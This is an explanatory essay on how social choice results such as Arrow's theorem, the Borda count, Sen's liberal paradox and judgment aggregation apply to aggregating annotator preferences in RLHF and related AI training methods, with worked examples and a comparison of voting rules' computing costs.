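# Social choice theory for machines: which results on voting and preference aggregation can be turned into algorithms for AI systems

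## What does it take for a machine to aggregate preferences?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can reach one decision when its members want different things. Theorists work mostly by proving that a particular voting method has a desirable property, or that no method can have certain combinations of such properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival ways of electing a winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951.

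Companies that train AI chatbots also have to combine conflicting preferences. They train the model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. People disagree, but the chatbot still has to behave in some particular way, so some step in the training settles the disagreement, usually by a method nobody chose. Social choice theorists have studied how to choose a method for more than two centuries, but most of them had ballots and candidates in mind, and much of their work needs to be adapted before it can run inside a training process.

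### Voters, profiles and rules

A *voter* is anyone whose preferences count towards the decision. A voter who labels training data for an AI model is an *annotator*. The options are *alternatives*, or *responses* when they are a model's answers to a prompt. A *profile* is the full list of the voters' preferences, usually one ranking per voter. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a profile into a winner, a ranking, a set of scores or a lottery (a probability distribution over the alternatives).

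Suppose five annotators read three answers to the same question. Answers A and B differ in substance, and B′ is a slightly worse paraphrase of B.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | B′ |
| 2 | B | B′ | A |

In head-to-head majority contests, A beats both B and B′ by 3 to 2, and B beats B′ by 5 to 0. An alternative that beats every other in such contests is a *Condorcet winner*, so A is one here. The *Copeland rule* scores each alternative by how many others it beats, giving A 2 points, B 1 and B′ 0.

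The *Borda rule* gives an alternative one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points across voters. A gets 2 points from each of three annotators and none from the other two, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point from each of the three and 2 from each of the two, for a total of 7. B′ gets a total of 2, so B wins.

There is a case for either result. Most annotators prefer A to B, but two of the five rank A last, and nobody ranks B below second. Without B′, Borda gives A 3 points and B 2, so A wins, even though no annotator has changed their mind about A and B. B won the first count only because the options included B′, a worse copy of B.

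An *axiom* is a precisely stated property that an aggregation rule may satisfy or violate, and the example puts several of them to work:

- *Pareto optimality*, or unanimity: if every voter prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y. All five annotators prefer B to B′, and both rules respect that.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the result ranks x against y depends only on how voters rank x against y. The Borda rule just broke this one.
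- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking. Here the ranking is A, B, B′. Copeland returns it and Borda does not.

Sometimes no ranking matches the majority preference on every pair. In Condorcet's example, a third of the voters rank x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, and it can arise even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Arrow's theorem generalises the problem. With three or more alternatives, a rule that produces a ranking from every possible profile can satisfy Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives only if one voter is a dictator.

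### From comparisons to a chatbot

The usual way to train on human judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the standard version, which has three steps.

A language model first generates responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better of two. Repeating this across a set of prompts produces a long list of records, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. If all five annotators in the example compared every pair, they would produce fifteen records, including three for A over B and two for B over A. The next step does not use information about who made each choice.

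That step fits a *reward model*, a learned function that gives each response a numerical score. It takes in the records and puts out the function. The usual statistical assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that x beats y depends on the difference of their scores r(x) and r(y):

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If A and B were the only answers and A was chosen three times out of five, training would give A a lead of about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance.

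The fitted scores are the same whether the two votes for B are mistakes or reflect different values. The standard interpretation is that they are mistakes by annotators who are all trying to report the same underlying quality. If they instead reflect different values, the fitting step is an aggregation rule, and in the idealised case it ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does.

The last step produces the *policy*, the trained model's probability distribution over responses to each prompt. This step uses the reward model and some prompts to adjust the starting language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. In the ideal solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β·r), where r is the reward model's score for the response and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

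The size of β matters a great deal when people disagree. If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, then with β at 1, the lead of 0.41 yields A 60% of the time, which happens to match the annotators. With β at 5 it yields A about 88% of the time, and with β at 10 about 98%, even though the annotators are as divided as before. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy, so a property proved for the scores may not hold for the chatbot.

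Some methods skip or change these steps. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparison records without a separate reward model. Constitutional AI has a language model make the comparisons using a written list of principles. It does not specify who should write the list or how the writers should settle disagreements.

### How voting rules came into it

Arrow's theorem led to a large literature on which of his conditions to give up. Computer scientists later began to study voting rules as algorithms, in a field called *computational social choice*, and have held a regular workshop on it since 2006. For a decade or so, the field had little to do with training AI systems on human values.

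The first proposals came from machine ethics. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, considered self-driving cars and the algorithms that match kidney donors to patients. They suggested, in a parenthesis, that developers could model several people's moral values and let the models vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned much the same idea into an algorithm that learns a model of a society's preferences beforehand and aggregates them when a dilemma comes up.

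Baum raised an early objection in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020, online since 2017), arguing that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a machine to find. Designers must first decide whose views to include and how to measure them, and then how to combine them. A better voting rule helps only with the last decision. If all five annotators come from one office, neither Borda nor Copeland will make the result represent anyone else.

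RLHF then became standard, and the question became practical. In the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should choose the aggregation rule deliberately. One of their examples shows how much the outcome depends on that choice. Of 23 voters, 4 rank the alternatives A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A.

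- Borda elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.
- Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places, drops C and then elects A by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs, which here resolves a Condorcet cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, elects B.

The same ballots can therefore elect anyone.

The paper's proposals differ in where the vote takes place. In the simplest, it comes right after data collection. A jury ranks each set of responses in place of a single annotator, an aggregation rule merges the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the merged ranking as before. With the five annotators above as the jury, a developer who chose Borda would train on B, A, B′, and one who chose Copeland would train on A, B, B′. This needs no new technology, though a jury of five does roughly five times the labelling.

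A second proposal is to simulate the voters. The developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, runs it on a sample of characteristics that matches the affected population, and combines the predicted ratings into one reward. In another version, the simulated voters elect a winning response and the chatbot trains on the winners directly, with no reinforcement learning. The most radical version skips this training. Each time a user types a prompt, the system generates many candidate responses, holds a simulated election among them, and returns the winner. With 20 candidates and 100 simulated voters, a single reply requires 2,000 predicted ratings.

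Simulated voters are easy to add, but if the predictor misjudges how some group would rate an answer, the rule counts the mistake as that group's vote. Any axiom the rule satisfies then holds for the predicted profile, which may differ from the real one. The paper only sketches these designs and reports no experiments with them.

It also asks which classical axioms matter in this setting. The strongest candidate it offers concerns *clones*, alternatives that are identical or nearly identical to another one. In its example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split 26 to 26, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% under a rule that counts only first choices. The clone hurts the original here, whereas B′ helped B under Borda. Clones are much more common among chatbot responses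 than among restaurants, because a model asked the same question several times will often give the same answer in different wordings.

### Where training differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), writing at the same time as Conitzer and colleagues, were more cautious about applying social choice theorems to RLHF. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* lists four differences between the two settings.

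1. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates. RLHF has an endless space of possible prompts and responses, and annotators see only samples from it.
2. Voters in an election are a fixed group, and each typically ranks every candidate. Annotators may not represent the population, each compares a few pairs, and nobody guarantees which annotator sees which pair.
3. An election should produce a winner or a short list of winners. RLHF should produce a function that can score anything, including responses that did not exist when people gave their judgments.
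4. Social choice theorists judge a rule by its axioms, or by how much benefit its winners bring to the voters. Machine learning researchers judge a reward model by how well it predicts on new material.

Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt together with its response as an alternative, because the reward model has to score every such pair on one scale. Since nobody is electing a single winner, some axioms have no clear meaning, such as the requirement that there be no ties or that an alternative most voters rank first must win. Dai and Fleisig also consider it less pressing that a rule be *strategyproof*, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting preferences, because there are so many alternatives and the outcome is a scoring function. The two papers disagree on this point, since Conitzer and colleagues list strategic feedback among their concerns.

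Other axioms still apply once they are given new definitions. Dai and Fleisig describe each response by a list of numerical features and each voter by a list of weights on those features, so that a voter's rating of a response is the weighted sum. Unanimity can then sensibly be redefined to require that whenever every voter in the population rates one response above another by more than some margin, the reward model does so too, even for responses nobody saw in training.

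Dai and Fleisig's version of the Condorcet condition is less convincing. It compares the *average* rating of two responses across voters, which they say captures the idea of majority preference, but the average and the majority can disagree. Suppose three annotators rate A 1 point above B, and two rate B 3 points above A. B leads by 0.6 on average, so the definition requires the reward model to rank B first, even though the majority prefers A. The average also reflects how strongly people feel, and much of classical social choice theory is about keeping that separate from how many people prefer each option.

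### Four tests for a classical result

Researchers have since proposed many ways to put voting rules into training, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that some of them are still preprints and not settled practice. A classical result can become a working algorithm only if people can supply its inputs, a computer can produce its output in reasonable time, a trained model can represent that output, and the result extends to responses nobody has judged.

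Conitzer and colleagues say feedback should be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically produces natural, usable data that reveals nothing about their values. Asking them to rank neural networks by inspecting the weights fails because nobody can do it. A full ranking is easy enough for three responses, but ten responses require 45 pairwise comparisons if the annotator makes every one. Some rules also require information about how much better one response is than another, which a comparison doesn't provide. Theorists measure the resulting loss of welfare by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best attainable welfare and the welfare a rule achieves from limited information.

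Voting rules that look similar on paper can differ greatly in computing time. Borda needs one pass through the ballots. Another rule picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters. Finding it by trying every possible ranking means checking 6 for three responses, about 3.6 million for ten, and more than two billion billion for twenty. Better algorithms can avoid some of that search. "Reasonable time" conventionally means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of voters and alternatives, but a developer who wants to hold an election at every user prompt needs a stricter standard.

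An election can return any ranking of the candidates, but a trained model can produce only the rankings its parameters can represent. Developers choose those parameters rather than the ranking itself, which is why *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes classical results as hard to apply directly. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by multiplying their length by some number, and that A is the shortest answer, B′ the longest and B in between. The model can rank them A, B, B′ or the exact reverse, but it can't produce Borda's ranking, B, A, B′, whatever the annotators said. This is a small case of *linear social choice*, aggregation in which the output ranking must come from a linear function of the alternatives' features. Real reward models use far more features and can represent far more rankings, though still not all of them.

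A reward model cannot represent a cycle, because no set of scores can place x above y, y above z and z above x. It always turns the cycle into a ranking or a tie. A policy is a probability distribution, so it can represent the output of a randomised rule. The best-known such output is a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over alternatives that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin.

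A machine must also handle responses nobody has judged, which in practice are nearly all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists define an aggregation rule for a fixed set of individuals and a fixed decision problem, which makes it hard to say how the rule should extend to other cases. Training requires such an extension, and Halpern and colleagues identify three directions for it: to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users.

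Suppose there is a fourth answer, C, that none of the five annotators ranked. A developer can let the reward model score C by its resemblance to answers people have judged, but then the axioms that held for A, B and B′ may fail for C. Alternatively, the developer can predict where each annotator would have placed C and run the rule again on all four answers. This keeps the rule and its axioms, at least for the predicted rankings, but someone has to decide which answers to include, and under Borda, including B′ was enough to change the winner from A to B.

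## Which impossibility theorems bind an AI system, and which can it escape?

Arrow proved that any rule for combining several rankings into one must either allow something like the trouble B′ caused under Borda or give up another property most people would want. Theorists have since proved many similar results, which some writers on AI cite as proof that nobody can align a system with everyone. Such a theorem binds a system only if the system has to meet all the theorem's conditions, so the conditions need stating in full.

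### Arrow's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions on a rule for aggregating the preferences of a finite number of voters over a fixed set of alternatives.

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile. If ties are allowed, three voters can rank three alternatives in 2,197 different ways between them, and the rule has to handle them all.
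- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Pareto optimality*: as before, the result respects every unanimous preference.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: as before, only the voters' preferences between x and y affect how the result ranks that pair.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences the result follows in every profile.

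With three or more alternatives, no rule satisfies all five.

The usual proof starts from the first four conditions and shows that there must be a dictator. A group of voters is *decisive* if the result ranks one alternative above another whenever all the group's members do, however the other voters rank them. By Pareto optimality, the group of all voters is decisive. The proof then shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leaves a single decisive voter, who is the dictator.

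The first step is to show that a group that can decide one pair of alternatives can decide every pair. Suppose the result ranks x above y whenever everyone in a group G does and everyone outside G ranks y above x. Take a third alternative z and a profile in which G's members rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. The result has x above y by our assumption about G, and y above z because everyone agrees on that. Since the result is a ranking, it must also have x above z. The outsiders could have ranked x and z either way, and by independence the result for that pair depends only on how individuals rank x and z. So whenever everyone in G ranks x above z, the result does too, whatever the outsiders think. Similar arguments with the alternatives in other positions cover the remaining pairs, so G is decisive.

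The second step splits a decisive group into two parts, G1 and G2, and uses Condorcet's cycle.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | x | y | z |
| G2 | z | x | y |
| Everyone else | y | z | x |

Both parts prefer x to y, so the result ranks x above y. If it also ranks x above z, then G1 has prevailed on x over z against all the other voters. If it does not, then z is at least level with x and therefore above y, so G2 has prevailed on z over y against all the others. In either case, by independence, the part that prevailed would do so in any profile with the same split on that pair, and by the first step it is decisive.

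The argument might narrow the group from all five annotators to three, then two, then one, whose preferences decide the result however strongly the other four object. Unrestricted domain matters because it guarantees that the rule produces a result for each profile the proof uses.

### Does the theorem apply to RLHF?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) treated annotators as voters and concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule exists for training a model democratically. Mishra advised developers to publish the rule they use and to build models for particular groups of users instead of one model for all.

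This is looser than what Arrow proved. His theorem allows a rule to treat annotators equally, as Borda and Copeland both do. Mishra's illustration is also wrong. In it, 30% of annotators rank three outputs 1, 2, 3; another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality, which counts only first places, selects output 2. Majority rule selects nothing, because 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3 and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Mishra says that plurality selects output 1 and majority rule selects output 2.

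Standard RLHF is still subject to Arrow's theorem. Fitting the reward model produces scores whatever the annotators choose, and scores always form a ranking. The data doesn't identify the annotators, so none of them can be a dictator if they all label the same pairs. (An annotator who labels ten times as many pairs as another has ten times the weight.) At least one of Pareto optimality and independence must therefore fail. In the idealised case, where the scores rank responses as the Borda count does, independence fails.

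It is unclear how serious a loss it is to give up independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks on how little anyone has written to justify the condition. Arrow's own example was a candidate who dies after the vote, but this doesn't fit the condition, because the death leaves voters' preferences unchanged and independence compares profiles in which preferences differ. Some theorists defend independence as a protection against tactical voting, which they connect with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result on why voting rules give people reasons to misreport their preferences. There is a more practical reason to want independence in RLHF, where the alternatives are whatever the model happened to generate. It would be odd for the choice between A and B to depend on how many paraphrases of B were in the batch.

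Relaxing the requirement that the result be a ranking doesn't achieve much by itself. Gibbard studied rules whose results may contain inconsistent ties, such as x level with y and y level with z but x above z. If such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions except non-dictatorship, it has a group of oligarchs who get their way when they agree, and each of them can veto any result. The more useful ways to avoid Arrow's result change which cases the rule must handle, what information it receives, or what it produces.

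### Preferences along a line

Arrow proved that every rule fails on some profile, but that profile may never arise in practice. In 1948 Duncan Black found that majority voting works on a large class of profiles, now called *single-peaked*. In these profiles, the alternatives can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and, on either side of it, prefers alternatives that are closer to it. If the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority votes then always produce a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

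Suppose three annotators judge three answers to a medical question: a refusal, general advice and an exact dose. One ranks them in that order and another in reverse. The third likes general advice best, then the exact dose, then the refusal. General advice beats each of the others 2 to 1, and the exact dose beats the refusal 2 to 1, so the majority preferences contain no cycle.

With three alternatives, the one in the middle of the line can't be anybody's last choice. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no line fits Condorcet's cycle, because every alternative in it is somebody's last choice. The original five annotators meet this condition on the line A, B, B′, because nobody ranks B last. The median annotator's favourite on that line is A, the Copeland winner.

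With an even number of voters, majority voting can still give inconsistent results. If one of two voters ranks C, A, B and the other B, C, A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin fixes this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking that fits the same line.

To take this route, a developer needs grounds for believing that one line fits everybody on every prompt. Answers to a medical question also differ in length, tone and accuracy, and if one annotator judges by caution and another by length, cycles can return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves a group's preferences closer to a single line, but annotators who work alone don't have that discussion.

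### Strength of preference

Arrow allowed rules to use only each person's ranking of the alternatives. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen extended the framework to allow richer information, and found that putting numbers on each person's preferences does not escape Arrow's impossibility unless the numbers are comparable between people.

Suppose one annotator rates A 6 and B 5, and another rates A 2 and B 4. Adding the ratings gives B the win by 9 to 8. If the first annotator had expressed the same opinions on a hundred-point scale, as 60 and 50, A would win by 62 to 54. A rule that must give the same result in both cases cannot add ratings, and Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility remains when each annotator's scale is their own. If differences between ratings mean the same for everyone, the rule can add them up. If only levels are comparable,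 it can favour the alternative with the highest minimum rating, which here is B, with 4 against A's 2.

Somebody therefore has to decide how much one person's utility counts against another's. The economist Eric Maskin doubts that anyone can do this well, which is partly why he defends Borda's rule. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he points out that an experimenter can test whether a person prefers x to y by offering both, but has no comparable test for how strong the preference is. Choices between lotteries do yield numbers, but these reflect attitudes to risk. This is a common objection to Harsanyi's theorem, which uses such choices to justify adding utilities. People can also gain by exaggerating the strength of their preferences, even when there are only two alternatives.

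A reward model doesn't get round this by producing numbers from simple comparisons, because those numbers measure only how the annotators divided. If three annotators prefer A and two prefer B, A's lead over B is the same even if the two care ten times as much as the three.

Some impossibilities remain even if everyone's welfare is fully known. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggested that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems because it rests on incomparable preferences and on the need to keep voters honest, though honesty is not among Arrow's conditions. Eckersley was more worried by population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome consequences, such as that for any population of very happy people,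 some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. His proof builds a cycle of comparisons, each backed by a strong intuition, and learning the ranking from human feedback would not remove the cycle. Eckersley proposed leaving some comparisons undecided and proved that there must be at least two, because if there were only one, the other comparisons would together determine its answer. The system then needs a way to act when a comparison is undecided, such as asking a person or choosing at random, and Eckersley considers none of the options ideal.

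### Lotteries

A policy can also follow a randomised rule. The simplest is *random dictatorship*, which picks one voter at random and follows that voter's ranking. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule for alignment.

It also meets natural probabilistic versions of all of Arrow's conditions. Every draw produces a ranking, and if everyone prefers x to y, x always ranks above y. The chance that x ranks above y equals the share of voters who prefer x to y, so other alternatives don't affect it. No voter is a dictator before the draw. With the five annotators, A comes first 60% of the time and B 40%, whether or not B′ is among the options.

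The drawback is that two people who ask the same question can get opposite answers, and 40% of the time the system gives an answer that most annotators ranked below an available alternative. Compromises also do badly. If half the voters rank A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, then C is never chosen, although nobody ranks it last. And if one annotator in a hundred ranks a dangerous answer first, the system gives that answer in about one conversation in a hundred. *Maximal lotteries* are less prone to this last problem because they use majority margins.

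A developer who wants a lottery also has to preserve it through training, since a high β would make the choice almost fixed.

### A weaker independence condition

Maskin himself avoids Arrow's impossibility by keeping rankings and relaxing independence. Take 100 voters, of whom 45 rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z. Borda gives x 145 points and y 110. If the 45 now move z to the bottom, x still has 145 but y rises to 155 and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Arrow's independence condition forbids this reversal. Maskin thinks the reversal is reasonable, because a voter who places z between x and y probably sees a bigger gap between them than one who places z below both.

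Maskin's modified condition therefore requires the same result for x and y only if each voter ranks them in the same order in both profiles *and* has the same number of alternatives between them. Plurality still violates this condition. In Maskin's example, loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win. Rubio is never between Trump and Kasich on those ballots, before or after the move, so the condition requires the result for Trump and Kasich to stay the same, but under plurality it changes.

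Maskin proved that Borda is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition together with unrestricted domain and some undemanding requirements:

- The rule treats voters alike and alternatives alike.
- Raising x against y in someone's ranking never hurts x against y, and breaks a tie in x's favour.
- If separate groups all arrive at the same strict ranking, its top alternative also comes top when the groups combine.
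- Small changes in the shares of voters don't cause a jump from one strict preference to its opposite.

The core of the proof again uses Condorcet's cycle. When the three groups are equal in size, a rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike must tie all three alternatives. Here a third of the voters put y two places above x, and two thirds put x one place above y. The tie means that one voter of the first kind cancels two of the second, as in the Borda count. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) explores what else the weaker condition allows, and Maskin credits Gendler with a rule for three alternatives that meets every requirement except the one about combining groups.

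This is the best defence of ordinary RLHF and its Borda-like ranking, but it doesn't cover the case of B′. Maskin treats an absent candidate as one that everybody ranks last. With B′ last on all five ballots, Borda gives A 8 points and B 7. When two annotators move B′ up between B and A, A falls to 6 and B wins. The modified condition permits this reversal because the number of alternatives between A and B has changed on those two ballots. Maskin also wouldn't call B′ a spoiler, because he uses the word only for a candidate that changes the winner by moving from last place to *first*.

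His argument about strength of preference is weak here too. He assumes that, before seeing the ballots, an observer has no reason to treat one alternative differently from another. That is reasonable for a rule chosen before anyone knows the candidates. But a developer can read the responses and see that B′ comes between B and A only because it is nearly the same as B.

### Sen's liberal paradox

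Mishra's second argument rests on a theorem Sen published in 1970, which needs neither independence nor a full ranking. Sen proved that no rule can make a choice for every profile, reject an alternative if everyone prefers some other one, and give at least two people a private sphere. A private sphere is a pair of alternatives that differ only in something personal to one individual, whose preference decides between them.

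In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the libertine to it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than leave it unread. To respect the prude's right not to read the book, the rule must rank nobody reading it above the prude reading it. To respect the libertine's right to read it, the rule must rank the libertine reading it above nobody reading it. Yet both would rather the prude read it than the libertine. Whichever alternative the rule chooses, it violates somebody's right or a unanimous preference.

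Mishra's version has three possible outputs about a political party: "fascist", "not fascist" and "complicated". Annotator A ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and annotator B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". The example as printed contains no contradiction, because Mishra lets B decide both of the disputed pairs, and choosing "not fascist" respects B's decisions without violating any unanimous preference. The paradox would appear if B ranked them "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated", with A deciding between "fascist" and "complicated" and B deciding between "not fascist" and "complicated". Even then, it is hard to see why a public claim about a party should be treated as a private matter for any one annotator to decide.

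Sen proved only that *some* preference profiles produce a conflict, so his theorem doesn't support Mishra's inference that any AI system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. A chatbot can also use different settings for different people. If each user decides how it talks to them and cares only about that, everyone can have their way. The conflict returns when people care about what the chatbot tells others. Leaving each user in charge then means overriding some unanimous preferences, as when the libertine gets the book in Sen's example, though many people would accept that.

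### Voting on a list of principles

People could choose the principles for Constitutional AI by voting on each one. A legal example shows what can go wrong. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both that the defendant did the act and that the contract forbade it.

| | Defendant did it | Contract forbade it | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
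| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the *discursive dilemma*, each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both grounds for liability and still rejects liability. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) traces the dilemma to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager and the philosopher Philip Pettit, and describes how Christian List and Pettit turned it into the first of many impossibility theorems about combining judgments.

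List and Pettit considered rules that accept any set of consistent individual judgments, produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments, and treat all judges equally. They added a fourth condition, *systematicity*, which requires the collective judgment on each proposition to depend only on the individual judgments on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition. If the agenda contains two propositions and their conjunction, as the judges' agenda does, no rule meets all four conditions. Condorcet's cycle is a closely related case in which the propositions are "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "z is better than x".

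Suppose three people vote on a chatbot's principles, with each decided by majority. The first accepts that the chatbot should provide any information a public library would, that libraries provide lock-picking instructions, and that the chatbot should therefore explain lock-picking. The second accepts the library rule but denies that libraries provide such instructions. The third accepts that libraries provide them but rejects the rule. Both therefore oppose explaining lock-picking. A majority then supports the library rule, a majority agrees that libraries provide lock-picking instructions, and a majority opposes letting the chatbot explain lock-picking. These positions contradict each other, and the training process will resolve the contradiction in a way nobody voted for.

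One solution is to vote only on the general statements and derive the rest, though in this case that means explaining lock-picking against the wishes of two people out of three. Voting only on particular cases avoids this, but leaves the chatbot without principles for new ones. A third option is to raise the threshold for passing a statement. If each statement needs more than two thirds of the votes, three statements that can't all be true can't all pass, because at least one voter would have to contradict themselves by accepting all three. For ten statements that can't all be true, though any nine of them can, the threshold has to be more than 90%, which would leave the list with nothing on most questions that divide people.

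### Deciding from a sample

In Arrow's theorem, every voter ranks all the alternatives, but AI training uses judgments from some people on some prompts. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this with a large population and a large set of issues, each with the same number of possible outcomes. The aggregation rule receives only a random sample of pairs, each made up of one issue and one person's ranking of its outcomes, and must produce a ranking for every issue. Together, these rankings must belong to a limited set, much as a trained model can represent only some rankings.

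When each issue has two outcomes, Qiu borrows a standard bound from machine learning. Let d be the largest number of issues on which the available results include every possible combination of answers, a measure known as the VC dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, every available result agrees with the sample and with the population at rates within ε of each other, provided the sample size is at least

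(c/ε²) · d · (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

for some constant c. Choosing the result that agrees with the most sampled judgments then comes within 2ε of the best the population could get. Halving ε requires at least four times as many judgments, and a more flexible model needs more of them. Qiu gives no value for c, and d is enormous for a modern neural network, so the formula is of little use for deciding how many annotators to hire. It also assumes a random sample of people and issues, which a team of contractors is not.

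With three or more outcomes, Arrow's impossibility returns. Qiu proves that if every combination of rankings is available, no rule satisfies probabilistic versions of Pareto optimality and independence along with a condition called *convergence*. Convergence requires the rule to rank two outcomes the same way almost always once the sample is large, unless the population is evenly split between them. The theorem needs no separate condition against dictators, since the rule cannot tell people apart. The proof divides the population into equal blocks of people who agree and treats each block as one of Arrow's voters.

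The convergence condition also rules out choosing by lottery. A rule that picks one annotator at random from the sample and follows that person's ranking ranks A first 60% of the time however large the sample grows, so it never settles. Qiu includes the condition to exclude "indecisive" rules, but a developer who doesn't mind a policy whose answers vary has no reason to accept it.

A second theorem covers models that can produce only some rankings. Qiu calls the order "x above y" *privileged* if, whenever an available result has y above x, swapping the two gives another available result. The impossibility holds if privileged orders form a loop through three or more outcomes of some issue. Qiu shows that without such a loop, some sets of available results escape the impossibility, but not that all do.

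The reward model that scores answers only by length escapes the impossibility. It can rank the answers only as A, B, B′ or as B′, B, A, so A and B′ can trade places but the rankings can't form a loop of three. A majority vote between A and B′ meets Qiu's conditions unless the population is exactly tied. The model escapes only because it can never rank B first, even if every annotator likes B best.

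## Which voting rules can a computer run in reasonable time?

A developer who has decided which axiom to give up must still choose among several rules, and some take far longer to compute than others. An algorithm is usually considered fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if it has no fast way to find one. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

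### Fast rules

To run plurality, a computer reads only the first choice on each ballot, and for Borda it reads each full ranking once. Copeland requires the majority result between every two alternatives, so the computer has to count each pair on each ballot. Two other rules use the same counts and can also handle cycles in the majority results.

- *Ranked pairs* goes through the majorities from widest to narrowest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
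- The *Schulze rule* looks at chains of majorities. If x beats y and y beats z, there is a chain from x to z, and it is as strong as its narrowest majority. One alternative ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back.

In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs accepts C over A and B over C, then rejects A over B, so B wins. B also wins under Schulze. B's chain to A through C has a strength of 3, the margin of B's win over C, while A's win over B has a margin of 1.

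With n voters and m alternatives, the work is roughly as follows.

| Rule | Steps | With 100 voters and 100 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | n | 100 |
| Borda | n·m | 10,000 |
| Copeland | n·m² | 1 million |
| Schulze | n·m² + m³ | 2 million |
| Ranked pairs (simple version) | n·m² + m⁴ | 101 million |

A laptop performs billions of simple steps a second, so none of these is a problem.

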